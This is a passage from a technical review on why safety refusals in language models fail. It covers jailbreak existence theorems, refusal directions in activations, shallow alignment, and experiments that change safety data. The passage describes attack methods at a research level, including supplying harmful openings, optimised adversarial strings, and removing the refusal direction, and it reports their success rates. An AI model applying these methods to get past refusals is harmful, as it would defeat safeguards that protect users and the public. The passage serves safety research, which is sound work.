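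Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, uses distance instead of labels. An item counts as new if it is farther than r from everything in the sample, and the chance of drawing a new item is estimated by the share of sampled items that are farther than r from all the others. For prompts, the distance could measure similarity in meaning. This approach is less precise. For 10,000 items, Maurer's guarantee at 95% confidence is only that the estimate is within about 8 percentage points of the true value. A single example can also make a large difference. Maurer constructs a case where most points are far from one another but close to one central point, so nearly everything is missing unless the sample includes that point, in which case nothing is.

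These estimates are hard to apply to a real safety set because they assume random draws from the prompts that the model will receive, while developers filter and balance their data and remove duplicates. If they removed duplicates thoroughly, every remaining request would be the only one of its kind, and the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass would be 100%.

A missing kind of prompt is also not the same as a failure. Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into two parts:

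accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-supported kinds + B × accuracy on the rest,

where B is the share of prompts with too little support. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests of either sort, a B of 12% costs nothing. The coverage explanation requires the second accuracy to be much lower than the first, and no count of training examples can establish that.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, count failures directly and put an upper limit on the probability that the next session with an AI system will produce a kind of failure testers haven't seen. Testers can check the limit after every session and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. The method can also correct for a known difference between the test tasks and real use. But it assumes that future prompts come from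 a fixed distribution, whereas an attacker chooses prompts because they cause failures.

### How an adversary changes the arithmetic

If a model fails on every prompt in a region that accounts for one in a million possible prompts, its average error rises by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Training that minimises average error therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to correct the failure, and a test on ordinary prompts will probably miss it. But an attacker who knows about the region can choose every prompt from it and succeed every time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes the probability of a failure from whether one exists.

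The number of regions grows quickly because each topic can be combined with every framing, language and format. With 50 topics, 20 framings, 40 languages and 10 formats, there are 400,000 regions. The 89,642 safety examples in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning could cover less than a quarter of them, even if each example fell in a different region.

Whether gaps in training coverage matter depends on how refusal generalizes. If a model could learn each topic, framing, language and format separately and then combine them, it would need to see only 50 + 20 + 40 + 10 = 120 elements in training. Ordinary abilities must work somewhat like this. According to the coverage explanation, refusal combines less well, so gaps among the 400,000 combinations lead to failures. Counting combinations shows that such gaps can exist, but not how the model behaves in them.

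### Why robustness can require more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a learner can have enough data for ordinary accuracy but far too little for robustness. They define *robust error* as the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong under at least one permitted perturbation.

In their main model, each input is a list of d numbers. An unknown list θ, with entries of typical size 1, is the centre of one class, and −θ is the centre of the other. Each input is the centre of its class plus random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation σ of roughly a constant times d^(1/4), so for large d it is much larger than the signal in any single entry.

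One labelled example is still enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The classifier multiplies a new input by the example, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The signal contributes about d to the total, while the noise mostly cancels.

An attacker who can shift every entry by up to ε will choose each shift to lower the total, so the shifts add up instead of cancelling. If the classifier averages n examples, each of its weights still contains noise of about σ/√n, which lets the attacker lower the total by about εdσ/√n. The total stays positive only if n is larger than roughly ε²σ², which is ε²√d.

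Schmidt and colleagues prove that some constant times ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%. They also prove that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust error of nearly 50%, no better than giving all inputs the same label. More computing power doesn't help, because the examples contain too little information. The attacker can estimate θ from the same examples and shift new inputs by that estimate, after which the two classes look alike. For a fixed ε, making d a hundred times larger requires about ten times as many examples.

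The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In their second model, every entry is either +1 or −1 and matches the centre of its class slightly more often than not. Rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values undoes any shift smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough, even for robustness. In experiments on images, adding a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robust recognition of handwritten digits, which are almost black and white, but made no real difference for colour photographs. A network trained on perturbed photographs, a method called adversarial training, fitted its training set even under attack. It classified about 87% of new photographs correctly, but only 47% when an attacker could perturb them.

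The general lesson probably applies to language models, but the formula does not. A prompt isn't a list of numbers that an attacker can change by ε, and no simple rounding step undoes a rewording. The theorem also assumes that the learner has no information about θ beyond the examples. Safety training starts with a model that has already learned the language and a good deal about which activities are harmful, so it may need far fewer examples.

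There is some evidence that a few hundred examples can be enough. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), training on 500 examples produced strong resistance to jailbreaks. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that training on a full set of 40,000 examples cut the attack success rate to between 1.0% and 2.5%, and that 700 examples selected from that set worked about as well. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because both papers tested particular attacks, whereas robust error counts every permitted perturbation. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* also gives evidence that coverage helps, since training on more varied jailbreaks improved resistance to two methods that were not in the training data.

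### The argument that jailbreaks always exist

Two theories go further and conclude that any model with a remaining tendency to misbehave has a prompt that will bring it out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight w, and a well-behaved one. A prompt changes the weights. Text that the bad component would be more likely to write is evidence for that component, and the model shifts towards it, as in Bayes' rule:

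new odds = old odds × (probability of the prompt under the bad component / its probability under the good one).

If each added sentence raises the natural log of the last factor by β on average, about ln(1/w)/β sentences make the odds even. If β is 1 and w is one in a million, that takes 14 sentences, or 28 if safety training reduces w by another factor of a million. Under these assumptions, making bad behaviour rarer lengthens the prompt an attacker needs but does not rule out such a prompt. Because this result concerns long prompts, it gives no reason to expect a jailbreak within a few characters of a refused request.

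Su and colleagues address perturbations more directly by dividing each prompt into a *concept*, the information it asks about, and a *query*, the wording around it. In "Tell me how to make a cake", the cake recipe is the concept and "Tell me how to" is the query. They assume that an attacker can change only the query, and that the concept alone determines which answers are possible while the query affects how likely each one is.

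They also assume that safety training does not remove harmful answers from the model's possible outputs. For a given concept, the model has n possible answers, some harmful, some safe and a few irrelevant. Its response to a prompt is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1, which is a point in a space called a simplex. With three possible answers, the simplex is a triangle. The *harmful zone* is the set of points where the harmful answers' total probability is at least p. p should be small, because an attacker who can ask repeatedly needs about 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer.

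The last assumption is about the attacker, who can find queries that move the model's response up to a distance ε towards the harmful zone. The conclusion is that the attacker can jailbreak the model on this concept with a probability of at least

1 − γ(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a increases as the harmful share of the possible answers rises further above p. The number γ measures how densely, compared with an even spread, safety training places models in the part of the simplex from which the attacker can't move them into the harmful zone.

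The theorem is strong because the safe zone is so small. Suppose 101 of 1,001 possible answers are harmful and p is 5%. A point chosen uniformly at random from the simplex gives the harmful answers about 10% of the probability, and with so many answers it almost never gives them less than 5%. The safe zone, where they get less than 5%, takes up less than a billionth of the simplex. Unless training concentrates models heavily in that zone, a jailbreak is almost certain.

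But in a space with 1,000 dimensions, making a distribution 3% narrower in every direction makes it trillions of times as dense. A γ of that size makes the lower bound negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Refusal training probably concentrates responses far more than that, since it teaches nearly the same short reply to every harmful request. A model can put almost all of its probability on a single refusal, even though Su and colleagues are right that no hand-built safety set can match the number of harmful answers in the pretraining data.

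The theorem also puts no limit on how much the prompt changes. The distance ε measures how far the output moves, and the theory assumes that some query produces that movement. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) addresses this gap with "refusal-escape directions", small shifts of a harmful input that turn a refusal into an answer while the model still interprets the request as harmful. Its theory treats inputs as continuous, but an attacker who can only type has to find words that produce such a shift.

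*RAPO* (2026) gives a simpler account, in which harmless material dilutes the harmful part of a prompt. If a plain harmful request produces a safety signal of δ, surrounding it with k harmless ideas reduces the signal to δ/(k + 1). The paper sets the threshold for refusal at δ. Taken literally, adding one harmless idea would therefore always prevent a refusal, yet Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' tests. Dilution may still contribute to failures on elaborate framings, in which case those failures could occur even on topics that the safety data covers well.

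### Whether harmful answers remain within reach

Both existence arguments hold only if harmful answers keep some probability after safety training. More recent theory often makes the same assumption. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), for example, treats the model as having a harmful mode and a safe mode, and assumes that training never reduces the harmful mode's probability to zero.

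The premise is almost always literally true. A language model gives every possible next token, and therefore every possible answer, a probability above zero, unless the software discards unlikely tokens. The size of that probability is what matters. With p set at 0.01, the harmful reachability that Kapoor and colleagues measured for plain requests puts Mistral 7B, on average, inside Su and colleagues' harmful zone without any attack. Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models are much lower, at 0.004 each, and fall outside the zone, although the measure may be too low because it leaves out unlikely answers.

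*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a reason why these weaknesses remain. Language models tend to continue a text in the way it began. Once a refusal has started, the rest of it is already likely, so training has little to correct in the later words. The paper shows that the training signal is concentrated on the first few tokens, so training barely changes how the model continues after a harmful opening. This supports the rival explanation that safety training changes only the first few tokens of a response, because the problem arises even for requests that the safety examples cover.

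*Beyond Safe Data* cites further evidence that harmful abilities survive safety training, including the finding that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can undo it. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, so this finding doesn't show that prompts alone can bring those abilities out.

### Changing the objective: E-RLHF

Su and colleagues blame part of the problem on the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model earns a reward for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the version that existed before this stage. In the ideal solution, the probability of an answer is proportional to

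(its probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If a refusal's reward exceeds a harmful answer's by 10β, the odds of the harmful answer fall by a factor of about 22,000, but they don't reach zero. The penalty keeps the model useful, and it also preserves traces of the reference model's harmful answers.

Their modification, E-RLHF, changes the penalty only for harmful prompts. For these, it compares the new model with the reference model's answers to a safer version of the prompt, such as one with an added instruction to follow ethical standards, rather than its answers to the original. In theory, this removes any answer that the reference model would never give to the safer version. But few answers have a probability of exactly zero, so in practice E-RLHF makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them.

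Su and colleagues tested the idea in a variant that learns directly from ranked pairs of answers. The attack success rates in the table are averages over plain requests and ten kinds of attack.

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench (100 requests) | Helpfulness (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 44.47% | 40.09% | 6.3 |
| Standard preference tuning | 42.00% | 28.40% | 6.8 |
| E-RLHF variant | 36.95% | 20.89% | 6.6 |

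The gain is modest and depends on the wording of the added instruction. With the least effective of four versions, the HarmBench average was 41.90%, and the AdvBench average was slightly worse than under standard tuning. When the researchers also added the instructions to harmless prompts, seven of the eight averages were worse than under standard tuning. Since the method adds no new harmful requests to the training data, the improvement suggests that some failures come from the objective rather than from missing examples.

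### Existing is not the same as being cheap to find

A jailbreak that exists may still be too expensive to find. If each random attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, the search costs about a dollar when p is one in a thousand and about a million dollars when p is one in a billion. The existence theorems don't distinguish these cases, although only the first would worry the operators of most public services. ASR@N is more informative here because it fixes the number of attempts.

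*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to try candidate prompts from a pool in random order until finding a universal jailbreak. If none of the candidates works, it reports a minimum cost at 95% confidence instead of declaring the model safe. That minimum applies only to random search through that pool, and an attacker who learns from each refusal might pay much less. Wolf and colleagues' proof is more worrying here because it includes a procedure for constructing the prompt, and they used that procedure successfully on real models.

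Limited computing power can also hinder the defender. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters on prompts and on answers face computational barriers that may be impossible to overcome. The result concerns filters separate from the model, so it would hold no matter how many examples the model's safety training included.

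## What synthetic models and internal measurements show

These results don't settle whether refusal generalizes less broadly than the abilities it should restrain. This is hard to test on commercial models because their training data is secret. Researchers can instead invent a language and train a model on it from scratch, which lets them control exactly what the model learns to refuse. They can also measure the activations of real models to see how refused prompts differ from answered ones.

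### An artificial language with a built-in gap

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) separates the task in a request from the thing it is done to. Whether a request is harmful depends on both: "design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. The paper uses an invented language with 12 task words, each standing for a code that replaces every symbol in a text with another. Each input has two task words and a text of 15 to 25 symbols, and the right answer is the text after both replacements.

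Of the ten task words used in safety training, eight count as safe and two as unsafe in one kind of text, and the numbers are reversed in the other kind. The model learned to answer unsafe inputs with a row of identical "null" symbols, which stand in for a stock refusal, and to carry out the tasks in safe inputs as before.

The other two task words never appeared in safety training, although each had an exact synonym among the ten that did. The model had learned all 12 words earlier, so it could carry out the tasks. The experiment builds in mismatched generalization to imitate a real case, a harmful request in a language that the safety data leaves out.

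Jain and colleagues safety-trained models with about 3 million parameters using three methods: supervised fine-tuning, a form of preference tuning called direct preference optimization (DPO), and unlearning, which teaches the preferred answer and penalises the unsafe one. They ran each method at two learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model. All six models carried out safe tasks with at least 98.6% accuracy and gave null symbols for ordinary unsafe inputs with at least 99.6% accuracy. The table shows how accurately the models carried out tasks they should have refused, so lower figures are safer.

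| Method and learning rate | Ordinary unsafe input | Safe and unsafe task words mixed | Safe and unsafe text mixed | Held-out task word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 0.0001 | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised, 0.00001 | 72.8% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO, 0.0001 | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO, 0.00001 | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Unlearning, 0.0001 | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
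| Unlearning, 0.00001 | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |

The two accuracies for ordinary unsafe inputs (null symbols and tasks carried out) add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of one total. The table's first column of results is best used as a baseline for the others. With unlearning at the higher learning rate, a held-out synonym for the task word raised the accuracy for tasks carried out from 5.0% to 98.5%, so refusal hardly transferred to the synonym. The higher rate made every method safer on ordinary unsafe inputs but did not improve safety on the held-out words, where the DPO and unlearning models did slightly worse.

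The mixed inputs combined something safe with something unsafe and were meant to represent competing objectives. But safety training used only unmixed inputs, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of competing objectives from the effect of being missing from the training data. It does show that absence from the training data is a poor guide to how often refusal will fail, because mixed task words got past refusal far less often than held-out ones, although safety training included neither.

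With only ten task words to learn from, a model can memorise which words to refuse instead of learning what they do. A large language model has seen real synonyms in many shared contexts, so it is more likely to treat them alike. Jain and colleagues also held out the same two words throughout. Their result is good evidence that a coverage gap can cause almost total failure, but not that gaps in real safety data are wide enough to do so.

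*Beyond Safe Data* uses a second invented world, made up of drugs and their effects, to test how far a model's abilities extend beyond its training data. In this world, describing a drug's side effects counts as harmless, but naming a drug that would cause a given injury counts as harmful. The researchers removed every harmful statement from the pretraining data of a 135-million-parameter model and then taught it to refuse harmful requests. The model refused when asked directly, but when the researchers supplied the start of the answer, it answered 30.60% of harmful requests, apparently by reversing what it had learned about side effects. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

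So a model can acquire a harmful ability that no training example demonstrated, and developers can't easily remove it by filtering. But the experiments tested supplied openings and later fine-tuning, not reworded requests, so they provide little evidence about whether refusals fail when the prompt changes slightly.

### What safety training changed inside the models

Jain and colleagues then examined the activations of their small models. For each layer, they computed the average activations for safe inputs and for unsafe ones, and measured where each new input fell:

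τ = distance to the unsafe average − distance to the safe average.

A positive τ means the input is closer to the safe average. After safety training, the two kinds of input formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers, and the clusters were further apart for the training methods that made models refuse more reliably.

The separation came from a small change in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A layer multiplies the activations a that reach it by a matrix W. If safety training adds ΔW to that matrix, the layer computes

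(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa.

For safe inputs, ΔWa was close to zero, so the layer worked almost as before. For unsafe inputs, ΔWa was larger and pushed the result in directions that the original matrix hardly used. When a jailbreak succeeded, ΔWa was about as small as for a safe input, and the activations were close to the safe cluster. The model then processed the input much as it would have without safety training.

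This comparison included only successful jailbreaks, so some resemblance to safe inputs was expected, because a model's activations must differ somewhere between prompts it refuses and prompts it answers. In a more informative test, Jain and colleagues varied the number of artificial tokens added to unsafe inputs from one to ten. The tokens were optimised to make the model comply, and the activations moved steadily towards the safe cluster as more were added.

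They also multiplied the weight change, ΔW, by factors between 0 and 1.5, where 0 undoes the safety training and 1 leaves it unchanged. With factors above 1, the models with supervised training resisted jailbreaks better and lost little accuracy on safe inputs. This is causal evidence that ΔW produces the refusals, but it complicates the coverage explanation because the models became more robust without new examples. DPO and unlearning models did not benefit.

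Jain and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model's top output score is to small changes in the input. Safety training lowered this sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones. Small changes to familiar kinds of unsafe input were therefore less likely to disrupt refusal. This suggests that the failures came from inputs outside the range that safety training covered, rather than from fragile refusals within it.

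In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the chat versions separated safe from unsafe requests into clusters, and the weight change in Llama 2 again lay mostly in directions that the original weights hardly used. But Meta had not released a version with instruction tuning alone, so Jain and colleagues had to compare the chat models with purely pretrained ones, and some of the difference may have nothing to do with safety. The Llama tests also used only plain requests, so the finding that jailbroken inputs land near the safe cluster rests on models thousands of times smaller than the ones people use.

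### Refusal as a direction in the activations

Activations at any point in a model form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a simple way to find a direction in that space linked to refusal. The researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones. They then removed the resulting direction r from the activations a with the formula

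a′ = a − (a · r̂)r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and a · r̂ is how far a extends along it.

The chat models tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction r from the activations at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r instead made them refuse harmless instructions. Because the researchers changed the activations and then observed the behaviour, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation. The experiment shows that refusal depends on this direction, but not that a reworded or misspelled prompt succeeds by weakening it.

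Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Such regions occurred in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet pushing activations along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The categories seem to share one control and differ mainly in the style of the refusal. If so, a model may still be able to refuse requests on a topic missing from its safety data, provided the unfamiliar prompt activates the shared control.

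In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse several published types of jailbreak and examined how its activations shifted. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to particular features of the prompts, such as role play or a fictional setting. The researchers traced the ability to recognise one type of attack to a single small direction. Removing the words that triggered these smaller directions made the model refuse less, even after the extra training. The model had apparently learned some surface features of the jailbreaks in its training set, much as Claude v1.3 seems to have learned to recognise role play.

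*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) also suggests that refusal relies on surface cues. Switching off neurons that matter for reasoning made the model reason much worse, but it refused about as well as before. However, the model may not need reasoning to recognise a plainly worded harmful request, so it could still refuse in this test even if its refusals don't rely on surface cues.

Jain and colleagues concluded that jailbroken prompts look harmless to the model. But *Minionese* (2026) summarises conflicting work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In their experiments, a model could still represent a prompt as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. Either finding could fit the coverage explanation. Pretraining may teach a model to recognise harm in many forms, while the safety examples teach it to refuse only some of them.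 New examples would then have to teach the model to refuse more of the forms it already recognises.

### Too narrow or too shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues give a rival account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, which places the problem in the training examples' answers rather than their prompts. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock phrases. A pretrained model with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with a refusal phrase. Safety training therefore only had to change how answers begin to prevent most harmful answers to these instructions.

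To see whether it did more than that, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to the chat model and its pretrained counterpart, one token at a time, and compared their probabilities for the next token. The two models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. A simple extreme case shows why this is a weakness. Write the probability of a whole harmful answer as

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token).

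Training can bring P(answer) close to zero by lowering P(first token) alone. If that token appears anyway, nothing prevents the rest of the answer. The usual training data don't correct this, because people rarely write answers that start to help and then refuse. Once the model nearly always starts with a refusal, reinforcement learning doesn't correct it either, because the model almost never generates a harmful opening that could be penalised.

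As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 256 examples in which the response starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. The table shows attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the prompt, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
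| Optimised string added to the prompt, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Only the added strings change the prompt, and they kept more of their effect than the supplied openings did. These strings are chosen to make the model start with an agreeable phrase, so deeper refusals should help more against them than against other prompt attacks. Some of the gain may also have come from extra training on ordinary refusals, since about half of the training samples had no harmful opening.

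Depth doesn't fully describe the problem either. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, the researchers inserted a short harmful phrase after many tokens of refusal, and the model often continued harmfully. Such attacks require control over the model's answer, which an ordinary chat user lacks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that the model still represents the harm as it continues a harmful answer. The researchers interrupted answers with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and measured the activations there. The longer a harmful answer had run, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one.

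Whether a trained model's differences from the untrained model are concentrated on the first words depends on what the training answers look like. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes models that write an assessment of the request and a decision before they answer. These models differed from the untrained model across the assessment, most strongly near the decision.

Shallow training explains why a model keeps going after a harmful start, while narrow coverage could explain why a changed prompt produces that start. To measure how much each contributes, researchers could train four copies of one base model on equal numbers of harmful requests. Two copies would see a narrow range of topics, wordings and languages, and two a broad range. Within each pair, one copy would learn only plain refusals and the other would also learn to recover from harmful openings. The researchers would then test all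 four on perturbed requests of a kind missing from every training set, without interfering with the answers. Broader requests should help with or without recovery training if narrow coverage is the main cause, and recovery training should help even with a narrow range of requests if shallow refusals are the main cause.

No published experiment appears to vary both the form of the answers and the range of the prompts. The closest is in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, where the model drafts an answer and checks it before replying. Trained on a single source of jailbreaks, this model resisted several attacks better than one trained in the usual way on more examples from the same source. More varied jailbreaks in training also helped, so both factors seem to matter. However, drafting and checking an answer is a different skill from recovering after a harmful opening.

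### Refusals as outliers

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, November 2026) also attributes the problem to the form of the answers. It calls stock refusals an "outlier mode" because they are nearly the same for every prompt and because the original model would have given them a low probability. In the paper's sample, half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with the same four words. For ordinary instructions, the most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers.

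One experiment compared how strongly different training answers push on the model's output layer. On the same four harmful prompts, the push measured 58.56 for a fixed refusal, 54.37 for a fixed sentence unrelated to safety, 26.22 for a fixed explanation of the refusal, and 7.34 for safe answers written for each prompt. Together with the speed at which models learn both kinds of fixed sentence, this suggests that models learn fixed refusals more like an arbitrary string than like a considered answer. However, the experiment used only four prompts, and the prompt-specific answers also differed from the fixed refusals in length and content.

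The main experiments tested whether safety lasts through further training on harmless instructions. Three pretrained models were trained first on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer before and after the second round.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Ordinary answers from a chat model | Prompt-specific safe answers |
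|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Prompt-specific answers gave the safest model at both stages in every case. The evidence that they make safety last longer is weaker. On Qwen, the harmful share rose by 29.9 percentage points with prompt-specific answers and by 25.6 with fixed refusals, so the model trained on prompt-specific answers ended safer only because it started safer. Prompt-specific answers led to the smallest rise of the three only on Llama.

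The researchers also tried Qi and colleagues' remedy with fixed refusals. Right after safety training, it lowered Mistral's harmful share to 15.7% but raised Qwen's to 64.8% and Llama's to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues had started from a chat model that already refused well, while these were pretrained models. The 1,000 examples with harmful openings may partly have taught them to write such openings.

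Loss of safety under later fine-tuning is a different problem from a jailbreak. The tests used AdvBench requests as written, so they don't show whether models with stock refusals fail more often when the wording changes. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) argues for a connection, on the grounds that training on refusals alone leaves safety dependent on a single direction that an attacker can suppress. Sensitivity measurements by Jain and colleagues suggest the opposite. They attributed the lower sensitivity around unsafe inputs to the sameness of the refusals, which would make a stock refusal harder to dislodge with a small change to a familiar request. Testing models trained on each kind of answer with the same perturbed requests would show which effect is larger.

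## Experiments that change or audit the safety data

The most direct way to test the coverage explanation is to change a model's safety examples, keep the rest of its training the same, and see which prompts it fails to refuse. Researchers rarely do this with large models, because each comparison needs another training run. Most of the published experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and several use only 50 to 200 harmful examples.

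### Identical safety data, different failures

Chang and colleagues built 150 models that all learned to refuse from the same examples. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three 1-billion-parameter models from separate pretraining runs. They gave two copies of each model the same instruction, safety and preference training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. The safety training used 110,800 examples from WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, which Olmo 3 also uses.

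Each finished model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The test set of WildJailbreak, a 2024 collection of requests that use jailbreak tactics, supplied 2,000 of the prompts. The other 1,212 combined 300 HarmBench requests with 91 hand-written templates. The researchers dropped any prompt that shared long phrases with the training data. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these failure rates between pairs of models to see whether both failed on the same prompts.

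Twenty answers give only a rough failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers divided each correlation r by a measure of how repeatable the two models' rates are:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b).

Here ρ_a and ρ_b measure how well each model's failure rates would agree with those from a second set of 20 answers. For one pair of models, the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

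Pairs of models built on the same pretraining run had an average corrected correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for separate runs on the same pretraining data and 0.779 for runs on different data. This ranking held for all 25 datasets. Repeating a pretraining run with the same starting weights and data order produced models that correlated with the originals, and with one another, at only 0.844. Small numerical differences in the computation were apparently enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

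Every model learned from the same safety data, so gaps in that data cannot explain these differences. The gaps could still explain much of what the models have in common. A correlation of 0.811 means that separate runs share about two-thirds of the variation in failure rates. But some of this overlap would exist with any safety data, because some templates work well against almost any model and some requests are easy to refuse.

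For the HarmBench prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated each template's strength and each request's difficulty, then subtracted both. The remainders correlated at 0.946 between copies of one run but at only 0.421 between separate runs on the same data. Whether a template works therefore depends partly on the request it is paired with, and the pairings that work vary from run to run. This is evidence against the idea that a model learns topics and framings separately and then combines them.

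Runs differ partly in how strongly each prompt activates the model's refusal direction. The researchers added or subtracted multiples of this direction while one model wrote its answers. Its average failure rate fell steadily, from 0.741 with two standard deviations subtracted to 0.214 with two added. They also took pairs of models from separate runs and, for each prompt, set the first model's activation along its refusal direction to the level measured in the second. Over 12 pairs, this closed 49% of the gap in the correlation between models' failures that separates separate runs from copies of one run. When they assigned the levels to the wrong prompts, the two models' failures became less alike.

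Separate runs seem to refuse through a similar mechanism but differ in which jailbreaks activate it. The evidence is causal, although it covers only one layer of small models trained on one dataset. How far refusal spreads from a safety example depends on how the pretrained model represents other prompts, so nobody can work out from a safety set's text alone which prompts it covers.

The results also give reason for caution about tests of a single model. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a copy from the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs, but on a model from a different run in only 27%. A perturbation that seems to expose a gap in the safety data may therefore reflect a quirk of one pretraining run.

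### Replacing the safety data

For one pretraining dataset, Chang and colleagues then trained the same three pretrained models again with different safety examples. They replaced all 110,800 examples with the same number from five other public sources, but kept the number of refusals to harmful prompts at 52,123 and left the preference tuning unchanged. The table shows how closely failure rates correlated between models.

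| Models compared | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run, same safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Separate runs, same safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same run, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Separate runs, different safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Changing the safety data altered the pattern of failures more than changing the pretraining run did. After the swap, models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.558. The researchers had predicted a correlation above 0.811, which would have meant that the pretraining run mattered more.

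Almost all of this effect came from the WildJailbreak prompts. The swap removed the 49,965 examples in the original safety data that came from WildJailbreak's training set. On the HarmBench templates, the swap made less difference than a new pretraining run. The researchers decided to separate the two sources only after seeing the results, but the gap between 0.390 and 0.854 is far too large to be a chance effect of which prompts they tested. Removing one type of example mainly changed how models handled that type of prompt, as one would expect from the coverage explanation.

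The direction of the change is harder to reconcile with that explanation. Models trained without the WildJailbreak examples should have refused fewer jailbreak prompts, as the researchers also expected, but their average failure rate fell from 0.49 to 0.25. For models pretrained on two other datasets, it fell from about 0.52 to 0.36 and 0.38. These averages combine both sources of prompts, but the failure rate on WildJailbreak could have risen only if the rate on the HarmBench templates had dropped by more than 63 percentage points.

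One possible reason is that WildJailbreak also contains harmless requests in jailbreak-style wording, with helpful answers, which may teach a model to comply with prompts that look like jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off with their harmless lookalikes. The swap can't confirm this explanation, because it changed all the sources at once. It does show that many examples of a type of prompt don't guarantee more refusals of that type, since the answers in those examples matter too.

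### Choosing examples by their activations

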